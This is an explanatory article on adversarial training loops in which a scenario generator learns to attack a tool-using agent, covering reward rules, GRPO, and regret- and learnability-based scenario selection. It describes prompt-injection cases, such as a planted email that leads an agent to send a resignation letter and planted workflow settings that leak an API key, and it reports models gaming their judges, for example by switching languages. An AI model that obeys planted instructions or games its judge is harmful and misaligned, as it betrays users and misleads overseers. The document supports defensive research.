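# Adversarial training loops between scenario generators and agent policies

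## The two learners and the game between them

In an adversarial training loop for AI agents, two models learn against each other. The agent policy (the agent) is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, and developers want to make it safe. The scenario generator (the generator) is a model that learns to build situations in which the agent does something unsafe. Developers train the agent on the failures that the generator finds, train the generator against the improved agent, and repeat. Many papers call the generator the attacker and the agent the defender. The method draws on reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward actions that bring more reward. It also draws on game theory, the mathematics of contests in which each side's result depends on what the other side does.

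### Why ordinary use seldom shows the failure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A rollout is one complete run of an agent through a scenario, including its tool calls and outcome.

A rollout can go badly wrong even when nothing is wrong with the user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's generator found in tests of its browser agent. The generator placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email while working, treated its text as authoritative, and resigned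 on the user's behalf. This type of attack, called prompt injection, is meant to divert an agent from its user's task through an instruction planted in content the agent reads.

Most rollouts contain no irreversible action that the user did not want. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, Claude classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. The typical example is an email to a customer, which the user presumably wanted in most cases, so unwanted irreversible actions are rarer still.

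Small numbers like these defeat ordinary testing. Suppose an agent takes an unsafe action in one rollout out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of turning up nothing at all, while a million rollouts in deployment should produce about 100 failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general form. If query i produces the behaviour with probability pᵢ, then the chance of at least one instance in n queries is

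1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

They also found that the probabilities differ greatly from query to query, and that much of the risk often sits in the few queries with the highest probabilities. This is a reason to search for those queries instead of waiting for them to appear. Another is that the forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which can fail when someone deliberately writes a malicious email.

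The argument predates language-model agents. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard tests of reinforcement learning agents are very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. Rarity also hurts training, because an agent that never encounters a malicious email in training gets no reward, good or bad, for how it handles one.

### One turn of the loop

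A generator makes such rollouts common. Its method depends on how much of the scenario it is allowed to write, which varies a good deal across recent systems.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator that OpenAI used in training its GPT-5.6 model. This generator may change a single tool response, or a small set of unprivileged files, in an existing task. The changes typically go in an email body, a region of a web page or a downloaded report, which keeps them close to what an outsider could really do to an agent. The generator in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) writes the user's request, the tool definitions and everything the tools return. It covers more kinds of failure, including harmful user requests and misleading tool descriptions, but there is no guarantee that a real attacker could set up the scenarios it writes.

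In each turn of the loop in *GPT-Red*, the training software picks a task, which consists of a conversation, some files and an agent to attack. It then picks a place where outside text can enter and a goal for the attack, such as getting the agent to reveal a simulated secret. The generator writes a candidate, tries it on the agent, reads the result and revises. Only the final submission counts. Automatic checks reject any submission that breaks the rules, and the generator gets no reward for it. Without those checks, the generator could get rewards by editing parts of the rollout that no outsider can reach. The agent then resumes its task with the planted text in place, the software computes a reward for each side, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

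A judge decides who won. It may be a program that checks, for example, whether the secret left the system, or another language model that reads the whole rollout. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the judge is a language model. The agent gets +1 if the judge finds the rollout safe and −1 if not, and another +1 or −1 depending on whether the agent met the legitimate part of the request. The agent's reward is the sum, from −2 to +2. The generator's reward for a scenario is the negative of the agent's average reward over several rollouts of that scenario.

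The second question is meant to detect over-refusal, where an agent declines legitimate tasks. A judge that scored only safety would give full marks to an agent that refused everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in chat models that use no tools. Its generator rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, making the harmless ones look suspicious, and it wins when the other side refuses a harmless one.

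### The vocabulary of games

A payoff table lists one player's strategies down the side and the other's across the top, and each cell holds the result of playing one strategy against the other. A strategy here is a complete policy that specifies what the player would do in every possible situation, so a single cell can represent even a long exchange of moves. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so one number per cell is enough.

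*AgentSafeEvo* sets up its rewards this way. In *GPT-Red* the rewards are often asymmetric, because the generator scores for achieving its goal while the agent scores for completing its task. If the agent ignores the planted text but fails its task, both sides can score nothing. Game theory describes such a contest only approximately, though the two sides' incentives still conflict.

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain the remaining terms. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

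A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. When an opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent is in effect part of the environment, so finding the best response becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) notes. Training one side against a frozen opponent, whose weights stay fixed, is therefore an attempt to find a best response to that opponent.

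A mixed strategy chooses among several strategies at random, with set probabilities. Language models do this naturally because they sample their output, so one generator can write one kind of attack in some scenarios and another kind in the rest.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, from which neither side gains by changing alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time, and the average result stays 0 if only one of them switches strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has such an equilibrium. The best result one player can guarantee equals the lowest result the other can hold that player to, and this number is the equilibrium value of the game.

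A strategy's exploitability is how far its payoff falls below the equilibrium value when the opponent plays the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock loses every round to paper, so its exploitability is 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, also does worst against paper, losing half the rounds and winning a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. Some definitions combine the two players' shortfalls. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds them, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages them. For an agent under attack, the shortfall that matters is its own. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, since that would take a perfect opponent. Developers can instead train a new generator against the frozen agent and measure how badly the agent does, which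 gives a lower bound on how badly it could do.

An equilibrium matters to people who build agents because it comes with a guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, as *Easy as ABCs* (2024) explains, an equilibrium strategy gives a player the best result available against an opponent who always responds perfectly. Liu and colleagues turned this into a theorem about safety. Suppose the judge gives a flat refusal a reward of zero and an unsafe answer a negative reward. A model can always refuse and get zero, so at equilibrium no prompt can push its reward below that, and every answer is safe according to the judge.

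The theorem guarantees less for agents than it may seem to. It assumes the judge's verdict is correct, and it applies only at an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues themselves describe as hard to achieve exactly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) likewise describes the equilibrium as the most robust solution but typically difficult to find with neural networks in general. The value of the guarantee also depends on the scoring. Under the rewards of *AgentSafeEvo*, an agent that leaks a file and finishes its legitimate task earns −1 + 1 = 0, the same as an agent that safely refuses a legitimate task. A guarantee that the score never falls below zero would therefore allow the leak.

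### A small example

A generator might have two attacks. Attack A plants a false claim of authority in an email, and attack B hides an instruction in a document. Both have real counterparts. Wallace and colleagues report that their generator posed as a trusted administrator and took control of prices on an office vending machine run by an AI agent. The same generator may also plant text in files, among other places.

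The agent can choose among three policies. Policy a guards against A, and policy b guards against B. Under policy c, the agent checks every unexpected instruction with the user, much as OpenAI's browser agent asks for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email. Policy c can still fail because users sometimes approve things without reading them.

The cells give the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does the unsafe thing. The numbers are invented.

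| Agent policy | Attack A: false authority claim in an email | Attack B: hidden instruction in a document |
|---|---|---|
| a: guards against A | 10% | 60% |
| b: guards against B | 60% | 10% |
| c: checks with the user | 20% | 20% |

The generator gains from a high number and the agent gains from a low one, so the game is zero-sum. The table does not count the user's time, and policy c uses more of it than a or b does. Policy c is not the best reply to A alone or to B alone.

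### From image classifiers to agents

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network give the wrong answer. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest way of making one to work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. Their method calculates which small change to the input would most increase the network's error, then takes one step in that direction. By 2017 researchers had shown that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning have the same weakness.

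The two-learner loop took a recognisable form in the same year, in work on simulated robots by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. A controller trained in one simulation often fails when the friction or the robot's weight changes, and they treated such differences as extra forces on the body. They trained a second network, the adversary, to apply forces at set points such as the feet or the torso. Its reward was the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The controller learned for a number of iterations against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learned against the frozen controller, and so on. Pinto and colleagues credited the underlying minimax idea to robust control theory and to a 2005 method by Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya.

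The researchers tested the method on five simulated bodies, training 50 controllers for each with different random starts. Without any disturbance, the results were mixed. The best controller from the new method scored 5,444 on a running robot, against 5,093 for the ordinary method, and 5,854 on a walking robot, against 5,418. It scored slightly lower on a hopping robot and a swimming one, and the same on the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. The gains were clearer when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, which the adversary had never changed in training. They also froze each finished controller and trained a new adversary against it, which roughly measures its exploitability. The adversarially trained controllers did better on this test too, but it used the same kind of pushing they had faced in training.

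Pinto and colleagues warned of two ways adversarial training can fail. If the adversary stays fixed, the controller can overfit to its behavior. If the adversary is too strong, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme case the controller can never do its task and has nothing to learn from. With robots, the remedy was to cap the adversary's force. Text has no such natural scale. For language models, rules about where a generator may write and what it may put there partly serve the same purpose.

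Developers began applying the loop to tool-using language models in 2025. In an early production case, OpenAI trained a generator with reinforcement learning and then retrained its browser agent on the attacks that worked. ARLAS, a research system that Wang and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own, trained a generator to insert malicious instructions into existing web tasks. In 2026, Wallace and colleagues trained *GPT-Red* against a varied group of agents at once, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. *CoER*, published that September, trains both the generator and the agent against past opponents as well as current ones. *AgentSafeEvo* followed in October and has a generator that writes the whole task.

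## How a generated failure becomes a policy update

Wallace and colleagues divide one turn of the loop into seven steps, and one of their published failures is easy to trace through them. A user asks an agent to find a document about a supplier's service terms. The agent searches the files, but GPT-Red, OpenAI's generator, has added what look like settings for an automated workflow to one of the results. When the agent runs on GPT-5.5, it creates the workflow, which is designed to leak an API key (a password one program uses to access another). When it runs on GPT-5.6, it identifies the text as a prompt injection and keeps looking for the document.

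### Building the scenario

OpenAI first picks a task. It takes most of these tasks from those it already uses to train its models to browse, read email, call functions and write code, rather than writing them for safety work. It typically converts them into adversarial scenarios by interrupting a rollout when a tool returns its result. The scenarios therefore involve much the same activities as ordinary training.

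The second step sets the entry point and the goal of the attack. The generator typically sees the user's latest message and the content of the response it will alter.

In the third step, the generator writes scenarios using a command line and a tool that runs the agent on any draft. After a trial, it may receive the agent's rollout, feedback from judge models and the probability the agent gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). Wallace and colleagues found that revising drafts this way succeeds more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

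Wang and colleagues' generator writes the whole task from a setting (such as travel or finance), an intent and a list of tool definitions. The harmful element may be in any part of the task, or arise only from the combination of parts. An untrained model cannot write such tasks reliably, so Wang and colleagues first trained the generator on about 20,000 examples, half adversarial and half harmless. Another language model produced the adversarial half by rewriting existing tool-use tasks.

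### Rejecting invalid scenarios

The fourth step in OpenAI's procedure checks both the attack and the task around it. Programs can test whether the altered text is short enough and still has the format of a real tool response, and language models test what programs cannot.

Some checks protect the task. When the generator replaces an image in a search result, the new image must keep the facts and figures that the agent needs to answer the user. OpenAI also trains GPT-Red to get harmful answers out of chat models. In that training, the software rejects submissions that do not resemble a plausible conversation. It also rejects submissions that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or similar change, because a harmful reply to those would tell the user nothing new.

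The training algorithm that Wang and colleagues publish has no rejection step. It relies on the generator's initial training and on written instructions to keep the request and the tools consistent. The reward can therefore favour impossible tasks, because it is higher whenever the agent fails to finish the legitimate work, for whatever reason. On an impossible task, even a perfectly safe agent scores +1 for safety and −1 for utility, which gives the generator a reward of 0, compared with −2 for a scenario that the agent handles well. The judge's instructions partly protect against this by requiring the judge, when a request mixes harmful and legitimate parts, to count only the legitimate parts that the agent could feasibly complete.

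A scenario can also be possible but test the wrong ability. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, train models to obey the right party when instructions from the system's operator, the developer, the user and a tool conflict. They point out that an adaptive generator could turn a simple counting task into one with thousands of words. The model would then fail at counting and learn nothing from the update about whom to obey. They chose tasks that should stay easy under attack and let the generator write only the lower-priority message, so the criterion for passing is fixed before the generator writes the attack.

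### Scoring safety and task completion

In the fifth step the agent resumes its task, and in the sixth the software assigns the rewards. Systems differ in how they combine safety with task completion. *CoER* and *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) use different rules from Wang and colleagues. *CoER* gives the agent a positive reward only for finishing safely. *ToolHazard* subtracts the score for the injected task from the score for the user's task. The table gives the agent's reward in each case, assuming that each task is either fully completed or not done at all.

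| Outcome of the rollout | Wang and colleagues | *CoER* | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, user's task finished | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Safe, user's task unfinished | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Unsafe, user's task finished | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Unsafe, user's task unfinished | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The differences affect how much risk an agent should accept. Suppose an agent always finishes the user's task but also obeys the planted instruction in a fraction q of rollouts. It earns 2(1 − q) on average under the rule of Wang and colleagues, and 1 − q under that of Mou and colleagues. Refusing earns zero under both, so attempting the task earns more than refusing even if the agent obeys the attacker nine times out of ten. Under *CoER*, the agent earns 1 − 2q and refusing earns −0.2, so attempting the task earns more only while q is below 0.6. That is still a lot of risk, but under all three rules an agent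 earns the most by resisting the attack and finishing the task.

When a request is harmful from start to finish, there is no legitimate work to complete, so Wang and colleagues give a safe refusal the full utility point, for a total of +2.

How a judge reaches its verdict also matters. Wang and colleagues use a language model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to judge an agent with 8 billion. The judge reads the whole rollout, including the agent's visible reasoning, and marks it unsafe if any step is unsafe, even if the agent later recovers. Wang and colleagues instruct it to treat everything in the rollout as evidence and never as a command, since text that can divert the agent might also divert the judge. Mou and colleagues use small programs that inspect the final state of a simulated environment. These programs always give the same verdict for the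 same final state, but they would miss a harmful change that the agent makes and then reverses.

### From rewards to advantages

The seventh step uses the rewards to change the weights. Wang and colleagues do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each rollout against others from the same starting point. If rollout j earns reward rⱼ, its advantage is

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − μ) / σ,

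where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

In the training runs, the generator writes five scenarios from each seed, and the agent attempts each scenario eight times. In an invented example, the agent completes one scenario safely in four attempts, scoring +2 each time. In one attempt it finishes the task but leaks a key, and in another it refuses the whole request, scoring 0 both times. In the last two it leaks the key without finishing the task, scoring −2 each time. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.66. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.90 for each safe completion, −0.30 for the refusal and for the finished task with a leak, and −1.51 for each leak without a finished task.

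Training then makes the tokens in the good rollouts more likely and those in the others less likely. Only tokens that the agent wrote count. The user's words and the tool results, including the planted text, stay in the context, but the agent does not learn to produce them. To keep a single update from going too far, GRPO compares each token's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones. If ρ is the ratio of new to old, each token contributes

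min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip holds the ratio within a small distance ε of 1. Once a good token has become more likely by that margin, raising its probability further brings no more gain.

The generator learns from the same rollouts. Its reward for this scenario is −0.5, the negative of the agent's mean reward. Suppose the other four scenarios it generated from the same seed received −2, −2, −1.5 and +1. The mean of the five is then −1 and the standard deviation is about 1.14, so this scenario gets an advantage of +0.44. Even though the agent's mean reward on it was positive, the generator learns to write more scenarios like it, because its reward was above the mean of the five.

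When all eight rollouts get the same reward, σ is zero and the formula is undefined, so Wang and colleagues set every advantage to zero. The agent therefore learns nothing from a scenario that always defeats it, even though that scenario earns the generator the highest possible reward. This is one reason they also weight scenarios by how much the agent's results vary.

### When the judge is wrong

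An incorrect verdict on one rollout also changes the advantages of the others. In the example, suppose the judge misses the leak in the rollout where the agent also finished the task. That rollout now earns +2 instead of 0, and its advantage rises from −0.30 to +0.73. Training then encourages the leak as strongly as it encourages the four good rollouts, whose advantages fall from +0.90 to +0.73. The refusal's advantage drops from −0.30 to −0.44, even though its reward is unchanged.

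Random errors of this kind partly cancel over many rollouts, but consistent errors are more dangerous because both models learn to produce whatever triggers them. Wallace and colleagues describe a test in which the model had to avoid emojis and other symbols. Their generator found that asking for a reply in Chinese made the checking program report a violation, and they say their generators often exploit ambiguous edge cases like this. Training on these verdicts penalizes the agent for answering in Chinese, even though doing so isn't unsafe.

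The agent can exploit the judge as well. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains chat models without tools and uses a language model as judge. Switching languages was an easy way for the defending model to evade the judge, so its reward is set to zero if it answers an English request with more than 30% of its letters from a non-Latin alphabet. The generator sometimes writes the harmful answer itself instead of a request for it. It gets no credit for a prompt when code blocks, numbered lists or similar formatting suggest this.

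In training, Guo and colleagues use a short Python program, rather than a language-model judge, to mark the answer for every task. They test each program on sample answers that should pass and others that should fail, drop the tasks whose programs get these wrong, and review the rest by hand. Relying on programs narrows the set of tasks. For example, the team leaves out harmful-request attacks because no simple program can mark those objectively.

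### Keeping the agent useful

A task-completion reward discourages refusal only in the scenarios where it applies. If every training scenario contained an attack, an agent could learn to treat any unexpected text as hostile without losing reward. Including harmless tasks means that this habit lowers the agent's reward. Wang and colleagues use 6,000 harmless seeds and 6,000 adversarial ones, and the generator writes the tasks for both. The published algorithm gives the generator the same kind of reward in each case, so it also rewards the generator for making harmless tasks difficult. That may help explain why their agent improved on some ordinary planning and tool-use tests.

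Their agent's instructions also forbid it to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out policy c from the small example above. This may suit automated training, where nobody is there to answer, but the agent gets no practice deciding when to ask.

Guo and colleagues include harmless tasks that a generator has rewritten to look forbidden. In one type, the instructions mention a password but state that it is not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. After training, the share of such tasks that a version of GPT-5-Mini handled correctly rose from 79% to 100%. On harmless tasks adapted from a separate password game, the share went from 91% to 90%. This safeguard against needless refusals clearly worked on tasks like those in training, but the second result shows only that such refusals did not become much more common elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary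 tasks such as writing and tool use, but the model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model still fell from 71% to 66%.

Combining safety and usefulness in one score can leave usefulness with little influence on the update. This happens when the safety scores in a group vary widely, the usefulness scores vary only slightly, and both are divided by a common standard deviation. Bullwinkel and colleagues normalize each kind of reward separately before adding them. When they used a weighted sum instead, average attack success rose on all four test sets, though results also varied more between runs. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which trains tool-using agents under prompt injection, also starts from separate rewards for utility and security.

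### Which model learns, and when

The simplest arrangement generates the scenarios once. Mou and colleagues had language models write 60 simulated environments as working programs, each with five user tasks and their starting states. They applied six types of attack to each of the 300 tasks, producing 1,800 candidates. After removing faulty constructions and attacks placed where the agent would never read them during its task, they had 1,040 left, and used 711 for supervised training and 329 for reinforcement learning. A fixed set is easy to inspect and reuse, but its attacks do not change as the agent improves.

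Guo and colleagues freeze the generator's weights but have it write new attacks throughout training. The generator tests drafts on the current agent, so the attacks get harder as the agent improves. Wang and colleagues compared a frozen generator that writes new scenarios throughout training with one that also learns. Before adding scenario weighting, they measured an attack success rate against the final agent of 31% with the frozen generator and 23% with the learning one, on a benchmark of 2,000 agent safety cases. New scenarios alone therefore do not account for the whole benefit of the loop.

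When both models learn, they can take turns or learn together. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the generator for ten steps with the defending model frozen, then freeze the generator and train the defending model. Switching after every step gave slightly higher attack success rates on most of their tests, but the differences were small compared with the variation across three runs. Wang and colleagues update both models at the end of every iteration. They keep both fixed while collecting rollouts, so they can use one batch for both updates and neither model learns from results against an outdated opponent. Liu and colleagues, in the chat-model work described earlier, use a single set of weights for both roles.

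Production models can take part in a slower version of the loop. GPT-Red trained against a range of agents, including models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 only after GPT-Red's own training had finished. Those attacks were one part of a much larger mix of safety and ordinary tasks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that users don't get access to its ability to generate attacks.

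OpenAI also measured how often each attack succeeded over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This gives a harder test than a random split would, but it leaves the most effective attacks out of training. The company had already used earlier generators to train the models before GPT-5.6, and it plans to train stronger ones. In production, one cycle of the loop can therefore span a generation of models.

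### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

Supervised training, like reinforcement learning, can turn a failure into an update. It makes each of the agent's actions in a complete rollout more likely, so it needs a person or model that can already respond correctly. *CoER* uses it after reinforcement learning. Generators saved from earlier training attack two stronger models, and the software keeps only the rollouts that separate checks mark as both safe and complete. The agent then learns from 5,760 demonstrations, including some from tasks without an attack.

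This final stage cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 0.2% and raised the share of tasks that the agent finished safely from 55% to 76%. The earlier reinforcement learning contributed to this robustness. When the researchers trained the original model on the same demonstrations, its attack success rate was 6.0%, against about 0.3% in the same comparison for the model trained in both stages. The adversarial stage also produced the generators that made the demonstrations useful. The method requires the stronger teachers, one of which resisted all but 0.4% of the attacks before any of this training.

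Demonstrations that contain no attacks protect an agent less reliably. Mou and colleagues collect their demonstrations in clean environments to teach the agent to use tools and format its actions properly. In a model with 4 billion parameters, supervised training alone raised the task completion rate from 38% to 67%, but it also raised the attack success rate from 25% to 30%. The full training, which includes reinforcement learning in attacked environments, brought the attack success rate down to 23%. In a model twice the size, supervised training alone lowered that rate from 36% to 23%, so better tool use does not always make an agent easier to divert.

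A preference-pair update takes two responses to the same situation and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. A failure that a generator has found serves as the worse response, and a rollout that ignores the planted text can serve as the better one. Researchers can also construct pairs without waiting for the agent to fail. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses about 8,700 training pairs drawn from all ten possible conflicts between two of its five levels of authority. A supervised stage first teaches the model to recognize the markers that separate the levels. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates its pairs from two conflicting text-processing instructions.

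Preference pairs also work inside a loop. AdvGame uses them to update both its generator and its defending model. Its developers had found GRPO unstable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues later got stable training with it and compared their method with AdvGame. With generators of the same size, AdvGame's model resisted more attacks on all four test sets, but it answered only 81% of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 96% for the GRPO model. The two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to the type of update.

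GRPO also takes more compute than some alternatives because it needs a group of rollouts for every scenario. *CoER* instead uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict the eventual reward and compares the actual result with that prediction. In a test with fixed attacks, GRPO took seven to eight times as long per training step as PPO on the same hardware. The agent it produced also finished fewer tasks safely against an adaptive generator, 37% compared with 47% for PPO.

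## Choosing scenarios the agent can learn from

Under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a scenario when all its rollouts earn the same reward, whether the agent always fails or always does well. The amount of training wasted this way depends on how often the agent fails.

### How often a group is mixed

Suppose a rollout scores 1 if the agent finishes the user's task safely and 0 otherwise, and the agent fails a scenario with probability p. A group of eight rollouts contains both results with probability

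1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

At a failure rate of 2%, the chance of a mixed group is about 15%, and the other 85% of groups produce no update. The chance rises to about 94% at a 30% failure rate and over 99% at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so a scenario that the agent fails 98% of the time produces updates as rarely as one it fails 2% of the time. If the agent fails once in 10,000 rollouts, only about one group in 1,250 is mixed. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but the chance grows slowly. At a 2% failure rate, a group needs 35 rollouts to have an even chance of being mixed.

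The exact split between successes and failures matters less than having both. When one rollout in a group of eight fails, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. The absolute values add up to 5.3, compared with 8 when four rollouts fail. Most of the waste therefore comes from groups where every rollout has the same outcome.

This waste may not show up in the average attack success rate. A generator can succeed half the time without producing any mixed groups if half its scenarios always work and the other half never do.

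Scores can also vary between rollouts for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose all eight rollouts leak a key, but four of them finish the user's task. Wang and colleagues' scoring rule gives the finished ones 0 and the others −2, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the leaking rollouts that finish the task more likely, and the agent learns nothing about avoiding the leak.

### The pull toward impossible tasks

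As noted earlier, a zero-sum reward can also pay the generator for writing tasks that nobody can complete.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) studied this problem with mazes and a simulated hopping robot. Unsupervised environment design means automatically choosing the features of a training environment, such as where the walls of a maze go. A generator trained only to lower the agent's reward is rewarded for walling off the goal. In the robot experiment, the researchers first limited the generator's force to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 training iterations. From then on, the generator could make the task impossible, and the agent's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

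One remedy is to reward the generator only for a specific unsafe act. Wang, Li and colleagues do this in ARLAS, the web-agent system mentioned earlier (*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, 2025). Their generator gets +1 if the agent leaks the user's private information and −1 if the agent either completes its task or fails without a leak, so the generator gains nothing by obstructing the agent. This reward still favours attacks that always work, and the researchers discard rollouts with zero advantage before each update.

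They also found that some of the web tasks they started with, which no generator had made, were impossible because they lacked information the agent needed. For reinforcement learning, they kept only tasks that a 27-billion-parameter model completed more than 20% of the time.

### Regret

Dennis and colleagues proposed rewarding the generator for regret, which is the best possible reward in a scenario minus the reward the agent gets. The numbers below are invented and use the same 0-or-1 scoring as before.

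| Scenario | Agent's average reward | Best possible reward | Zero-sum reward for the generator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar injection that rarely works | 0.95 | 1 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| New injection that often works | 0.40 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Resistible injection that always works | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Task that needs a missing file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The generator's zero-sum reward is as high for the missing-file scenario as for the injection that always works, but its regret reward for the missing file is zero because no agent could have done better.

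Nobody knows the best possible reward in a complicated task, so PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, estimates it by training a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents attempt each scenario several times, and the generator's reward is the antagonist's best result minus the first agent's average. If there is also a bonus for finishing quickly, the generator's reward is highest for the easiest scenario that the antagonist can solve and the first agent cannot. The scenarios should therefore get harder gradually as the first agent improves.

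The researchers tested the agents on mazes designed by people. In one labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents trained against a zero-sum generator reached it in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never did. In another maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the three models reach an equilibrium, and the generator and antagonist jointly play a best response, the agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Such an agent succeeds wherever success is possible under two further conditions. First, some policy must be able to do this. Second, the gap between success and failure must be larger than the differences among successes or among failures. Of the three scoring rules compared earlier, only *CoER*'s meets the second condition. Its reward for finishing safely is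 1.2 above the next-best outcome, while the other outcomes differ by at most 0.8. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, both figures are 2, so the condition narrowly fails.

In practice, the regret estimate depends on the antagonist. If neither the agent nor the antagonist can solve a scenario, the estimated regret is zero even when a better agent could succeed. Training the antagonist also takes additional compute.

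*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret for language-model agents without a second agent. A single model writes training environments as computer programs and learns to solve them. It also writes a hint for each one, such as part of the solution. The model's reward for writing an environment is its average score with the hint minus its average score without it. This reward is small for impossible tasks, which the model fails even with the hint, and for easy tasks, which it can solve without one.

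With a 30-billion-parameter model, *SPADE* beat the strongest fixed-environment method by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. It was designed to improve ability, not safety, but in a safety scenario the hint could tell the agent which text to distrust. A large gap would show that the agent can do the task once it recognizes the attack.

### Learnability

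Another approach is to look for scenarios that the agent sometimes solves. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, scored each training level by its learnability,

s(1 − s),

where s is the agent's success rate. The first factor is the chance of producing a successful rollout to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, so it is zero in exactly the cases where GRPO can never produce a mixed group.

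The scenarios in the table above have learnabilities of about 0.05, 0.24, 0 and 0. The injection that always works has the highest regret but zero learnability. It exposes a weakness that developers need to fix, but the agent never produces a good response for GRPO to reinforce. A demonstration from a stronger model, like those in the last stage of *CoER*, could provide one.

Rutherford and colleagues turned to learnability after finding that common estimates of regret, which rely on the agent's own predictions of its reward, were poor. They tested two of these estimates on 2,500 robot navigation levels spread evenly across success rates. One did not correlate with learnability and the other correlated only weakly, so the agent spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

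Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and typically draws half of each training batch from them. It was more robust than existing methods in all four of their test domains. They also tried scoring levels by the failure rate, 1 − s. In single-robot navigation, this worked about as well as learnability when they removed the impossible levels, but poorly when they did not. So the theory behind regret was sound, but using it required knowing which levels were solvable.

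*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the learnability score to select its environments. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the score did badly. In their mazes, a locked door occasionally blocks the only route, so the agent must find a key first. Such levels are rare among random mazes but harder than the rest. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability may miss them because it is based only on the final result, not what happened along the way.

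Their alternative compares the agent's result with the highest reward the agent predicted it could get at any point during the rollout. Errors in those predictions can give impossible levels high scores, so the researchers set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes levels that are possible but still too hard. In the mazes with keys, their measure substantially improved a standard method that replays high-scoring levels.

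Learnability has other limitations. Rutherford and colleagues limited their method to tasks with two outcomes and no randomness in the environment. If a tool fails at random half the time, the agent's success rate may stay near 50% however much the agent trains. A judge that scores at random can have the same effect.

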